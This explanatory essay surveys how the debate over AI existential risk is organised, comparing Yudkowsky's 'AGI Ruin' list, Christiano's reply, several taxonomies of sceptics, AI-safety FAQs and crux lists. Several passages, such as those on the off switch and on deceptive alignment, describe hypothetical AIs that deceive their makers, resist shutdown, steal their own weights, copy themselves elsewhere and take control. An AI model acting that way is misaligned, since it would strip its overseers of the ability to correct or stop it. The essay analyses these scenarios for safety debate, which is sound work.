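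Bensinger also added a point about when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky's list doesn't cover this, though it does cover how long rivals would take to catch up. Bensinger thinks AGI is probably less than 50 years away. He says he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that it was 200 years away, but he would still call it the largest single risk if it were 50 years away. He treats his ten points as cumulative evidence and doesn't think all of them have to be true for the risk to be high. He believes people could deal with each difficulty on its own, but the combination alarms him.

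The book has the most definite order. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) divides it into three parts. The first presents the basic case. The second is a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an advanced model named Sable, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book. The third covers how people are handling the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares spend several chapters on what an AI would want before they ask how it could beat humanity in a fight, the question covered in *Resources for Chapter 6*. That question was item 2 in the 2022 list. The change makes sense for newcomers, who have little reason to care whether an AI could kill them until they see why it might. Part of the new order also reflects how later chapters build on earlier ones. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, that chapter addresses hopes that remain even if training produces the wrong goals, including that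 AIs would trade with people or leave them alone. Neither hope has its own entry in "AGI Ruin".

The argument about the first critical try reappears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a comparison with space missions. Adler explains that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a craft enters its atmosphere, and by then they can't bring it back for repairs.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also makes a conditional claim, quoted in the LessWrong review of the same name, that everyone will die if anyone builds ASI with anything like current techniques. Someone who expects the science to stall, or governments to forbid the research, can accept that claim and still expect to survive. In item 4 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky argued that restraint by powerful developers only buys time unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

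In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wrote the book to cover the whole core argument on its own, and they answer further questions online. This avoids much of the difficulty Yudkowsky had in 2022, because a reader with a particular objection can look it up without disrupting the order for everyone else. Mowshowitz asked in 2022 for someone to write an organized version without the rants, and in his 2025 *Book Review* he called the book the best long explanation of why everyone would die.

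### Christiano's reply in the same form

Numbering the items made them easy to answer. Alex Lawsen's *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'* (2022) records his reactions as he read. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with numbered lists of his own in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which has 19 agreements and then a longer series of disagreements, most of them stated without argument. Christiano agrees that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup, and that governments may respond badly even if they see it coming.

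Several of Christiano's disagreements correspond to particular items. In item 11, Yudkowsky argues that an AI can't learn to do something like building nanotechnology through millions of safe practice runs. Christiano expects early systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those tasks in large projects alongside many people. In item 23, Yudkowsky cites MIRI's failed attempt to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down. Christiano considers this weak evidence because he thinks MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established sciences routinely solve. In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that people can't check any plan powerful enough to save the world. Christiano replies that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research.

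Christiano's most detailed answer is to item 13, where Yudkowsky suggests that once AIs learn to look aligned in order to deceive their makers, researchers won't see the problems that come later. Christiano replies that researchers can study this deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the deception kills everyone regardless of what other problems it was hiding, and if they succeed, they can go on to study those problems. So the hidden problems don't much change the overall chance of success. This argument works only if researchers have enough time to solve the other problems after solving deception, and Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear almost at once after a sharp gain in capability (item 15).

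Christiano agrees with item 3 that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accuses Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that they can't learn from earlier failures. Yudkowsky does say in item 3 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Their real disagreement is over items 10 to 15, where he argues against the usefulness of that information. Christiano expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, without a drastic leap.

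Christiano thinks the whole idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because aligned AIs could reduce the danger bit by bit, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the opportunities an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. A reader who agrees doesn't need separate answers to items 6, 7, 9, 11 and 30, since all of them concern what a pivotal act would require. Item 6 was also among those the DeepMind group disagreed with most. They thought the world did need to end the period of acute risk, but not through a single action by a few people. A reader who rejects the pivotal act still needs an answer to item 4, because careless developers will exist whether or not anyone plans such an act to stop them.

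Christiano also objects to arguing from a list of failed escapes. He says Yudkowsky doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for alignment, though he adds that most of his own disagreements with Yudkowsky aren't central to his hopes either. There can be many possible ways to succeed, just as there can be many dangers, and only one approach has to work. Showing that one way of using an interpretability tool would backfire doesn't show that every way would, because future researchers can choose among them. Yudkowsky's best answer is again item 3. Even if researchers have many approaches to choose from, they have to pick one that works before a fatal failure reveals which ones don't.

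## Classifications of sceptics by where they depart

A guest on the Doom Train who says "we could just switch it off" might be getting off at "AI won't be a physical threat" or at "we have a safe AI development process". Readers of "AGI Ruin" have to search 43 items for the ones that address a particular hope. Several writers have instead sorted the stops into kinds, which makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. For example, to persuade someone who thinks ASI will never exist, a pessimist needs evidence about technical progress, and evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals is irrelevant. Kinds also don't need an order, so writers can add a new objection to similar ones without renumbering.

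Choosing how to sort sceptics is difficult. Some writers classify them by the part of the argument they deny, some by the mistake the writer thinks they have made, and others by the future they expect.

### Five classes of counterargument

The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts positions by what they deny. Its author, who claims no expertise, made up the names of the five classes:

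- "Fizzlers" think ASI isn't going to happen, or is very far away. Some believe that only biological brains can be truly intelligent, and others that training data is running out.
- "How-skeptics" think ASI couldn't take over. For example, an AI without a body might be able to do nothing except communicate.
- "Why-skeptics" think it wouldn't want to. Any sufficiently intelligent being might recognize objective moral truths and adopt them.
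- "Solvabilists" think the danger is real but that people will deal with it in time, perhaps by building a special AI to solve alignment for them.
- "Anthropociders" think an AI takeover would be good, for instance because a more powerful being deserves to replace a weaker one.

In order, these groups correspond only roughly to denials of the five steps in the argument for catastrophe. Solvabilists come fourth, but they mostly hope to give AI the right goals, which denies the third step. The hope of detecting and disabling a dangerous system denies the fourth step, but the author assigns it to the how-skeptics. The classification has no entry for a ban on ASI, one of the four survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe.

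Some of the positions are not reassuring. The fizzlers include "apocalyptists", who expect nuclear war, an engineered pathogen or ecological collapse to end civilization before anyone can build ASI. An apocalyptist could put the probability of extinction caused by AI at zero and still expect everyone to die soon. Anthropociders can accept everything the pessimist predicts and object only to calling it a catastrophe. If "catastrophe" simply means human extinction, their position isn't a stopping point in the argument.

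Another group of fizzlers takes the "outside view", judging a prediction by the record of similar predictions rather than by its details. People have often wrongly expected that the world was about to change tremendously, and the author suggests that financial markets don't expect ASI soon. These are reasons to doubt the forecast, but they don't explain what would prevent ASI, so they are objections more than stopping points.

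Each position in the taxonomy is meant to refute the whole case for worry by itself. The author mostly treats each one as a single departure from the pessimist's view, "taking the other areas as a given". To test how-skepticism, a reader assumes that ASI arrives, that it wants to take over and that nobody has solved alignment, and then asks whether its takeover would fail anyway. Readers can then discuss what an ASI could do without also debating when it will exist.

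The author admits that this rule may leave out positions with "multiple complex dependencies". For example, someone might think that ASI is 40 years away and that alignment will take 30 years to solve. Neither belief is reassuring alone, since alignment could instead take a century or ASI could arrive in ten years, so neither counts under the rule. In a note after the list, the author gives several such combinations, such as expecting AI to be somewhat limited in ability and somewhat lacking in goals, but doesn't give them their own class. The author still thinks that many sceptics rely on a clear position on one issue, but the taxonomy can't establish whether real sceptics do.

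### Yampolskiy's two surveys

Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted sceptics and their objections separately. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the danger from uncontrolled AI is undeniable, and he wrote the survey partly to find ways of reducing scepticism.

He sorted the sceptics by the supposed cause of their belief. Some have no training in the subject, and others are AI researchers who specialize in something other than safety. Some are professional sceptics, whose organizations question everything. Some haven't read the literature, and others have met only weak versions of the argument. The last type has a conflict of interest or a psychological bias. An example is a researcher whose career and stock options depend on AI development continuing freely.

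Yampolskiy divided about 35 objections into six categories, mostly by content. The "priorities" objections are that ASI is too far away or that something else matters more. The technical objections, the largest group, include the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that an AI without a body can't hurt anyone. One category is for doubts about AI safety research, and another is for ethical objections, such as "let the smarter beings win". The miscellaneous category includes "AI regulation will prevent problems".

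The remaining category, "biased objections", is named for what causes people to raise them. It includes the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, an appeal to authority that an unbiased person could also make. Yampolskiy replies that the claim misrepresents what researchers think, and that a vote wouldn't settle the question anyway. Neither reply depends on showing that anyone is biased.

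Many of the 35 objections are not stopping points in the argument for catastrophe. For example, AI could still kill everyone even if climate change were a more urgent problem. Another entry, "AI can't be safe", is an objection to spending money on safety research, but someone who believes it has more reason to expect a catastrophe.

Yampolskiy also quotes a simpler scheme from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who hears three kinds of "but" when he presents the problem to a technical audience. Some people deny that it is real. Others accept that it is real but say nobody should try to solve it, because it is unsolvable or less important than something else. The third group proposes an instant solution that begins "can't we just". Russell's scheme separates people who reject the argument from those who accept it but oppose working on the problem, a distinction that the label "priorities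 objections" makes less clear.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, sorted scepticism "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". The campaign group PauseAI has since based a page of answers on it. Apart from a miscellaneous section, the survey has nine headings, which cover:

- illusions about time, such as the belief that a distant danger can wait
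- treating ignorance as safety, as in "we don't understand intelligence, so don't worry"
- the belief that other problems must come first
- the illusion that some achievement is impossible
- confidence that people will stay in control, or that only people are dangerous
- giving up, or having faith that things will turn out well
- "negative anthropocentricism", the authors' term for assuming that certain human qualities are beyond any machine, or that a machine would behave as people do
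- appeals to authority and attacks on people's qualifications
- using history to predict something unprecedented

Much of the content is the same as in 2021, but the headings now label the objections as illusions. Yampolskiy listed "Too Far" as a priorities objection in 2021, and the same claim is now under "Crux of Time Illusion". "Superintelligence is Impossible" was a technical objection and is now under "Impossible Illusion".

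### Whether sorting by cause prejudges the question

Anyone who classifies an objection as an illusion assumes it is wrong. A reader of the 2021 preprint complained that Yampolskiy wrote as if nothing could count in the sceptics' favour, when an honest reasoner would admit that some facts fit their view better and argue that the rest outweigh them. The same reader thought Yampolskiy was inconsistent about authority. Yampolskiy defined denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but when sceptics claimed that most researchers agreed with them, he said that scientific facts aren't decided democratically.

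The causes can be real. A researcher's stock options are a good reason to discount their assurance that everything will be fine, but they don't affect an argument that other people can check. Pessimists can have motives too. The forum taxonomy includes the sceptical suggestion that alignment researchers want funding, that companies want hype or favourable regulation, and that some people need an apocalypse to believe in. It lists this among the reasons for thinking that ASI won't happen, but the suggestion makes no sense as a stopping point there, because ASI could arrive whatever the people predicting it wanted. Someone who thinks it unfair to explain pessimists' views by their motives should be equally careful about explaining sceptics' views that way.

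Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy partly concede this. In their introduction they promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later they write that they can't in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda. They advise readers to consider possible motives on both sides.

There is some defence for the labels the surveys give sceptics. Yampolskiy calls the sceptics smart and ethical people, and says that overcoming their scepticism requires understanding its causes. That is probably right for persuasion, since a reading list suits someone who hasn't read the literature better than someone with a conflict of interest. Both surveys also respond to the content of most objections, so a reader can ignore the labels.

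Sorting sceptics by the mistake they make works best when someone has shown what the mistake is. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who claims that fears of AI rest on a false analogy with human nature because computers have no emotions. They quote the reply that a heat-seeking missile doesn't need to feel aggression to steer towards an enemy vehicle, and that an AI could likewise destroy people as a step towards some other goal. Shermer's objection does assume that only an emotional being would attack, and the heading "negative anthropocentricism" describes that assumption fairly.

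The method works less well when the objection is partly right. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say it "may be true" that current methods won't scale up to AGI, but they discuss this under the heading about treating ignorance as safety. They object to the conclusion that nobody needs to prepare, and a sceptic who says only that current methods won't scale hasn't drawn that conclusion.

The miscellaneous section of the 2023 survey better explains why each side finds the other so unconvincing. The deeper arguments for AI risk may reach only people whom the first arguments have already persuaded. Believers then notice that almost everyone who knows the answer to a given objection rejects the objection, and they feel confident in their view. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy use this to explain why weak objections persist in public, but it is at least as much a reason for believers to be less confident,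 because the people who might have found fault with the deeper arguments stopped before reaching them.

### Arguments without their owners

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six colleagues wrote out three common arguments from the media as numbered premises and conclusions, then asked whether the premises were true and the conclusions followed. They avoided the question of motives. They say it matters little who put an argument forward, and that a critic they quote may not accept the whole reconstruction.

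According to the "Distraction Argument", talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and draws attention to future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

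The premise of the "Argument from Human Frailty" is that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or poor foresight. There are other reasons to reduce those failings, so the conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender could call their lack of coordination a failing too, but then every harm from technology would be due to human failings, and the premise would be uninformative about AI.

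The third argument, "Checkpoints for Intervention", is that an ASI can threaten humanity only after people have passed up several chances to stop it. They could decide not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid fully automating the economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down.

The first of these arguments is about the effects of a public debate, and the second is about how to spend money. Only the last, the checkpoints argument, bears directly on whether the catastrophe happens, and its conclusion is only that people can prevent it. To make this a stopping point, a sceptic must add that people will prevent it, which Swoboda and colleagues doubt. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, no leading AI laboratory joined.

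Writing out the premises makes an argument easy to test but takes several pages per argument. Swoboda and colleagues cover the three arguments they believe are most popular, while the forum taxonomy lists dozens of positions with a sentence or two on each.

### Three doctrines

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts by the future they expect. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think the first country or company to build ASI will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" think people will lose control of ASI and probably die out. The "replacement doctrine" is a looser group of views in which AI takes over much of people's work, but separate states and a recognizable economy survive.

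All four authors work either at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, or at the AI company Conjecture. They are interested in what governments will do. A government that believes in dominance has a reason to race. One that expects replacement may treat AI as ordinary technological competition and see no need for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

As a catalogue of stopping points, the scheme has some odd results. Fizzlers mostly belong to the replacement doctrine, and solvabilists can belong to the dominance doctrine, whose supporters expect someone to solve the control problem in time. But dominance may be a catastrophe too. Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controls an ASI could overthrow their own government. An anthropocider might fully accept the extinction doctrine's forecast and welcome it. No doctrine covers why-skeptics who expect an uncontrolled ASI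 that treats people kindly.

*Three main views on the future of AI*, a forum summary, reduces the scheme to two questions: whether ASI is coming soon, and whether its makers could control it. It places people who answer no to the first question in the replacement doctrine. The paper does not divide people as neatly. In the 2025 version, Amadori and colleagues also use essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as examples of replacement, although both men expect dramatic progress within a few years. They cite Amodei for the dominance doctrine as well, because he has written that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage. He has also estimated a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, including through misuse. Amadori and colleagues accept that many experts hold views from more than one doctrine, but say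 the scheme is still useful for thinking about particular predictions.

### Where "we can switch it off" belongs

The switch-off objection has a different place in each scheme, and so a different burden of proof.

| Scheme | Place of the objection | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* | How-skeptics | Whether an AI could defeat the switch |
| Yampolskiy | Technical objections | Whether shutdown is practical |
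| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | Headings on control and on faith | Why anyone believes it |
| *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* | Last of five checkpoints | Whether one chance among several remains |
| Amadori and colleagues | No separate entry | How capable AI will become |

In the forum taxonomy, the off-button objection requires people to build an off-button into every AI, recognize when a system is becoming dangerous and disable it successfully, without any AI managing to interfere. The taxonomy puts the related hope that an AI "will allow itself to be reprogrammed" with the why-skeptics, because this AI wouldn't resist. The separation is useful because someone who relies on the button has to explain how people would beat a superintelligence that is trying to stay on, while someone who expects no resistance has to explain why instrumental convergence fails, given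 that an AI can't pursue its goals when it is off.

Yampolskiy lists together the hopes of shutting down an AI and of reprogramming it, and argues that reprogramming a running AI is as hard as shutting it down. He compares shutdown to stopping a computer virus, which he regards as a malevolent AI of very low capability. Switching off one machine doesn't stop a program that has spread to thousands. The comparison shows why shutdown could be difficult once an AI has copied itself, but it doesn't explain why an AI would try to copy itself.

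Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that an AI with an objective would have reason to disable its off switch, and that a deceptive one would avoid making people nervous enough to use it. They mention the switch under the heading about control but give most of their answer under the heading about faith, alongside a writer's remark that anyone could beat the chess computer Deep Blue into rubble with a hammer. An engineer who relied on a carefully tested shutdown procedure would also be classified under faith.

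The switch is one of five checkpoints, so it doesn't have to be reliable on its own. But Swoboda and colleagues argue that three of the others would fail along with it. An ASI good enough at planning and persuasion to get resources and weapons without permission can also store copies of itself elsewhere and make itself so essential to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. The only checkpoint left is the decision not to build the ASI.

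Believers in the dominance doctrine and believers in the extinction doctrine agree that nobody could control an ASI that its makers had failed to align. According to Amadori and colleagues, virtually all experts who think ASI is feasible in the near term share this view. Someone who thinks AI will stay weak enough for an off switch to work fits the replacement doctrine. The scheme has no category for someone who expects a true superintelligence and still thinks the switch would work.

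Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave the best-known version of the objection in 2016, when he asked: wouldn't people notice an AI trying to wipe them out, and turn off the computers? By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that he was concerned about malicious use rather than superintelligence. Being able to turn off an AI would do little to stop people who wanted to keep it running, so he may not have changed his mind about the original objection.

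## Answers to common questions and lists of cruxes

Readers of a list of common questions can start with their own objection, in roughly the words they would use themselves. Someone who thinks people could just switch off a dangerous AI can look for a reply without first working out whether that makes them a how-skeptic or a why-skeptic.

The website AISafety.info, PauseAI's page of rebuttals, and the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are collections of answers to common questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Crux List" also consists of questions, but he leaves the reader to answer them.

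### Who writes the answers, and how they are linked

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started AISafety.info as an interactive FAQ on existential risk. When the team asked other researchers for feedback in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the site had 280 answers and hundreds more in draft. Volunteers write and edit some of the material, and the site received about $100,000 in grants to pay small teams of editors. Anyone can comment on the document behind an answer. Some new questions come from forum threads such as *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, which encouraged people to make their replies slightly longer so that they would also answer similar questions.

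The site's "Objections and responses" section includes some sets of similar questions. For example, five questions begin "Isn't the real concern" and each name one concern: misuse, deepfakes, unemployment, surveillance or bias. Readers navigate by opening related questions below an answer. One early user found that the open questions piled up until they could no longer tell which had led to which. The team agreed that this was confusing and planned to change it.

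PauseAI is a community of volunteers, coordinated by a nonprofit, that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* is much shorter than AISafety.info, with six claims and a few sentences in reply to each. It summarizes the 2023 survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, but its headings are the sceptics' claims instead of names for illusions:

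- "We'll have a long time to prepare"
- "AI cannot have human-like capabilities"
- "AI cannot have goals or autonomy"
- "AI will not have uncontrolled power"
- "AI will be aligned with human values"
- "Regulation will prevent AI risks"

Readers with other objections can follow a link to AISafety.info. PauseAI answers objections to its own policy separately, in *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments*, which links readers who doubt the risk itself to further responses.

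MIRI's communications team assembled the book's supplement, which has a page for each chapter. Most pages open with a list of questions that the book already answers, such as whether machines can really become smarter than people (Chapter 1) and how AI could beat humanity in a fight (Chapter 6). So a reader with one of the most basic objections needs the book. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to read the supplement from end to end, and they invite readers to submit questions they have missed.

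Grouping by chapter works better for some chapters than others. On the Chapter 5 page, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a long list of hopes that a superintelligence might benefit people even if its goals are wrong. They say many of the answers overlap, and that two points are central: people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. They call the Chapter 11 page a "grab bag" of proposals and reasons for optimism.

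### "Why can't we just turn it off?"

All three projects answer the switch-off objection, but they give different reasons why the switch would fail.

AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off if it starts to misbehave?* mainly argues that an AI with a goal would resist shutdown because it couldn't pursue that goal once turned off. Similarly, a parent who places no value on their own life but cares deeply about their child would still resist a killer, because a dead parent can't protect the child. A corrigible AI, meaning one that works with people's attempts to correct it, would be better, but researchers don't know how to build a goal-directed AI like this even in simple cases.

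PauseAI answers the objection that people could just turn an AI off in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, an introduction to the subject, rather than in its list of six rebuttals. The introduction agrees that people could turn off an AI that was not superintelligent, but argues that a superintelligence would be able to predict how they respond. If it knew about the off switch, it might behave well until it was certain it could get rid of people.

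In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that companies would be reluctant to shut down the most powerful AIs, which run in corporate data centres and bring in revenue. When companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident, for instance that the test was contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a smarter AI that hides its plans. By the time its operators noticed anything, it might be running on stolen computers or in a rogue state's data centre.

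These reasons are compatible, but they answer different doubts. A reader who can't see why a machine would resist being switched off needs the first, since in the third Yudkowsky and Soares simply state that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide. Only the third challenges the assumption that companies would act at the first sign of danger. It also complicates PauseAI's concession, because people may leave an AI on for commercial reasons even when they can turn it off. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since a company that dismisses a clumsy attempt in a test might still act on a competent one.

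### Questions without answers

Mowshowitz's *The Crux List* (2023) breaks the same objection into a long series of questions. When would people realize that an AGI was out of control? Would major governments support shutting it down? Does it depend on a few cloud services, and would some country offer it safe harbour? How much economic damage would people accept, and for how long would they turn off the internet? Yudkowsky and Soares's rogue state is one possible answer to the question about safe harbour. This part of the list is about AGIs that are already uncontrolled, so Mowshowitz leaves the motive that AISafety.info explains until much later, when he asks whether AGIs will necessarily be agents with goals.

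Mowshowitz's list has more than 20 broad questions, most with many smaller ones under them. It starts with what counts as a catastrophe, then covers what uncontrolled AGIs could do, whether intelligence is a big advantage, how AGI might arise and how hard alignment is. Later sections are about regulation, "warning shots" (early failures that might alert people) and what laboratories will do when AGI is close. Mowshowitz includes a question only if he is very uncertain about it or has met strong disagreement, and if the answer could plausibly affect someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from losing control of AGI. This is looser than Englander's definition of a crux, which requires particular probabilities.

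Mowshowitz begins with what counts as catastrophic because people disagree about it far more than they might expect. The cases he raises include a future in which humanity never tries to reach the stars, a permanent dictatorship, and an extinction that is voluntary, slow and pleasant. He also mentions a Twitter thread of 20 scenarios, most of which people strongly disagreed about. He thinks it would be more correct to compare the value of different futures than to sort them into catastrophes and non-catastrophes.

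The second section is about which catastrophes count as a loss of control. In one case, people can stop any individual AGI whenever they like, but the side effects of AGIs competing for resources add up to a disaster. In another, people avoid losing control only by giving up AGI, and enforcing the ban requires a dystopia.

Mowshowitz tells readers that they can skip these two sections and start at the third if they care only about what will happen, not how to classify it. That is reasonable advice for someone making a forecast, but less so for two people trying to find out why they report different values of P(doom) (here, the chance of a catastrophe from AI), because they may differ only in how they define a catastrophe.

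He also advises against reading the list straight through, and he is wary of many of his own questions. People often arrive at questions of the form "how likely is X, given Y?" by starting with a good outcome they want and working backwards to conditions that would produce it. He thinks it is usually better to imagine the situation and ask what happens.

Mowshowitz believes the list is long because the debate has no compact central disagreement, only many disagreements that affect one another. This may be true of the debate as a whole, but we can't tell from the list whether it is true of any individual, since a hundred people with two cruxes each could produce a list just as long.

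Mowshowitz's list isn't neutral, even though it leaves out the rebuttals. He asks whether intelligence might stop being much use above the human level, then adds, "how in the world would that actually work?" His section on alignment includes more than 20 difficulties, many recognizable from "AGI Ruin", and he states most of them as facts. He gives "can't we just…" proposals their own heading among the possible solutions and calls most of them "bad alignment takes".

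### Cruxes that readers added

Mowshowitz asked for additions. One commenter supplied 14 questions about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and suggested a survey to see where people agreed. Another reader, replying on the forum LessWrong, proposed five more cruxes:

- whether AI favours the attacker in war
- whether an AI's capabilities or its ethics are harder to improve
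- whether AI tends to centralize power
- how hard it is to emulate human minds
- whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true

For the last four, the reader gives reasons to welcome either answer. If AI centralizes power, for example, a lone madman can't use it to endanger everyone, and if it decentralizes power, nobody has too much. The reader may be joking, but the examples show that two people can agree a question matters and disagree about which answer to hope for.

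The reader then concludes that nobody should claim that P(doom) is extremely high or extremely low, because nobody can know the answers in advance and each should change P(doom) a lot. The arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and thinks a question is equally likely to turn out either way. Their estimates under the two answers have to average 99%, so neither can be below 98%, and no evenly balanced question can change their estimate much. But a confident pessimist can agree that the five questions are open and deny that the answers would change P(doom) much. The reader gives no argument that they would.

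The reader also wants more deference to people with hands-on experience of AI, because the outcome depends on technical details. That may be right about emulating minds, but building AI systems doesn't give anyone special insight into quantum mechanics or war.

### What separate entries make easier

The best reason for writing separate entries is that a reader can start anywhere. Someone who asks about the off switch gets an answer in a few paragraphs, without first reading the case for short timelines. AISafety.info's editors help by recording other ways to phrase a question, such as "Why not just make an off switch for the AI?" for the answer about turning it off.

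Separate entries are also easy to share and correct. The organizers of the forum thread pointed out that linking to an existing answer takes minimal effort and that improving it helps everyone who reads it later. An editor can usually rewrite one answer in an FAQ without touching the rest, whereas changing the second stop on a line or the fourth premise of an argument can affect everything after it. Copies are harder to keep up to date. A LessWrong copy of AISafety.info's answer on surveillance describes who controlled access to the best models "as of early 2024". When AISafety.info posts its newer introductory articles on another forum, it adds a note that the latest version is on the website.

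An entry that stands alone still has to explain its background or leave it out. A commenter on the soft launch quoted the site's statement that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable" and asked, "Capable of what?" The team replied that it had to choose between leaving gaps in the justification, making the text too long and covering too little. Links help only if the reader knows that something is missing.

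### When one answer depends on another

AISafety.info's answer about the off switch has a gap of this kind. The comparison with a parent works only if the AI has goals that it will act to protect. The editors specify an "agentic" AI but don't argue there that future AI will be agentic, and they allow in a footnote that some modern language models may be corrigible. Someone who expects future AI to resemble an obedient chatbot could agree with every sentence of the answer and still believe that people can switch it off.

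AISafety.info's editors give the missing argument in *Isn't AI just a tool like any other?*. They argue that today's AIs already show some kind of agency, that a system designed as a tool would probably become more like an agent because agents are more useful, and that some companies openly intend to build agents. A sceptic about the off switch needs to consider these claims, but the working document for the off-switch answer lists four related questions, including "What is instrumental convergence?", and omits this one.

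The answer on unemployment also depends on an argument made elsewhere. AISafety.info's editors accept that AI could put many people out of work, but say they focus on extinction because a superintelligence able to outcompete workers might also be able to kill everyone. This would not persuade Moshe Vardi, the *Doom Debates* guest who thinks AI threatens jobs but not lives, unless he had already accepted the case for extinction.

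The supplement is more open about what its answers depend on. *Can we just pull the plug?* refers readers to the material on Chapter 4 for the warning signs and to Chapter 10 for computer security. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* answers no, explains that the worry is about future systems, and says that the argument for an aggressive international response is in the book. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, acknowledged these extensive resources but still thought the book's thesis depended on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A reader could look up dozens of smaller objections without noticing that these questions remained open.

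Answers that are each convincing may still be inconsistent with each other. In AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?*, an AI told to eradicate cancer might kill every living thing, knowing that nobody wanted this, because it pursues the exact goal people gave it. But *Could we tell the AI to do what's morally right?* says that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal safely and reliably. If so, the AI might end up wanting something else entirely. The difference matters to readers who hope to solve the problem with better instructions, because careful wording might help in the first case but would be useless in the second.

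The site's longer essay, *A case for AI safety*, connects two problems that readers of the separate answers have to connect themselves. The first is the danger of a badly chosen goal, which the essay illustrates with an AI that is programmed to maximize human happiness and drugs everyone. The second, the essay adds, is that people can't yet reliably give an AI even a goal that simple, so the real result would probably be worse.

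PauseAI's pages contain a similar apparent contradiction. In its rebuttal of "We'll have a long time to prepare", PauseAI says that continued progress makes powerful AI "inevitable at some point", but in its *FAQ* it says that "AGI is not inevitable", because building it takes expensive engineers and complex hardware. The two statements are consistent if the first means only that AGI will arrive unless somebody stops the progress. In its rebuttal on regulation, PauseAI says that policy often lags behind technology and that technical safety research is still crucial, although its own plan is for governments to agree a treaty that pauses AI. It presumably means that ordinary regulation will be too slow and that governments must do something much stronger. Someone who read only the six rebuttals could easily conclude that governments can't stop AI, and so see no point in campaigning for a pause.

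## Objections tied to premises and to the branches of a tree

Readers of an FAQ can accept an answer without noticing which other answers it relies on. Two catalogues avoid this by following the structure of the argument. Grace divided the argument for catastrophe into numbered parts and paired each objection with the part it attacks. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for small-group research projects, drew a tree of possible futures and let readers assign probabilities to the branches.

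### A case in numbered parts

Grace bases her version of the case on her reading and on countless conversations with people who worry about AI. It has three parts:

- Part I: If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and a system whose preferences are inconsistent may have reason to make itself more consistent.
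- Part II: If the systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Useful goals that are also safe are hard to find, harmful goals that are useful for a while are easy to find, and nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal.
- Part III: If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very probably be bad, because they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain control.

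By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Her 16 objections fall into four groups:

| Group | Target | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part I | "Goal-directed" has several meanings; the pressure towards it may be too weak to cause disaster |
| B | Part II | Slightly wrong values may be acceptable; AI may learn values accurately; human value may not be fragile; AI may care only about the near future |
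| C | Part III | Human power comes from society more than from individual intelligence; people with AI tools may keep up with AI agents; people may not trust AI agents; some tasks leave little room to improve; intelligence may not outweigh other advantages; a takeover may cost more than it is worth; there may be too little AI labour; AI may improve slowly; the key concepts are vague |
| D | The whole case | The same argument would apply to corporations |

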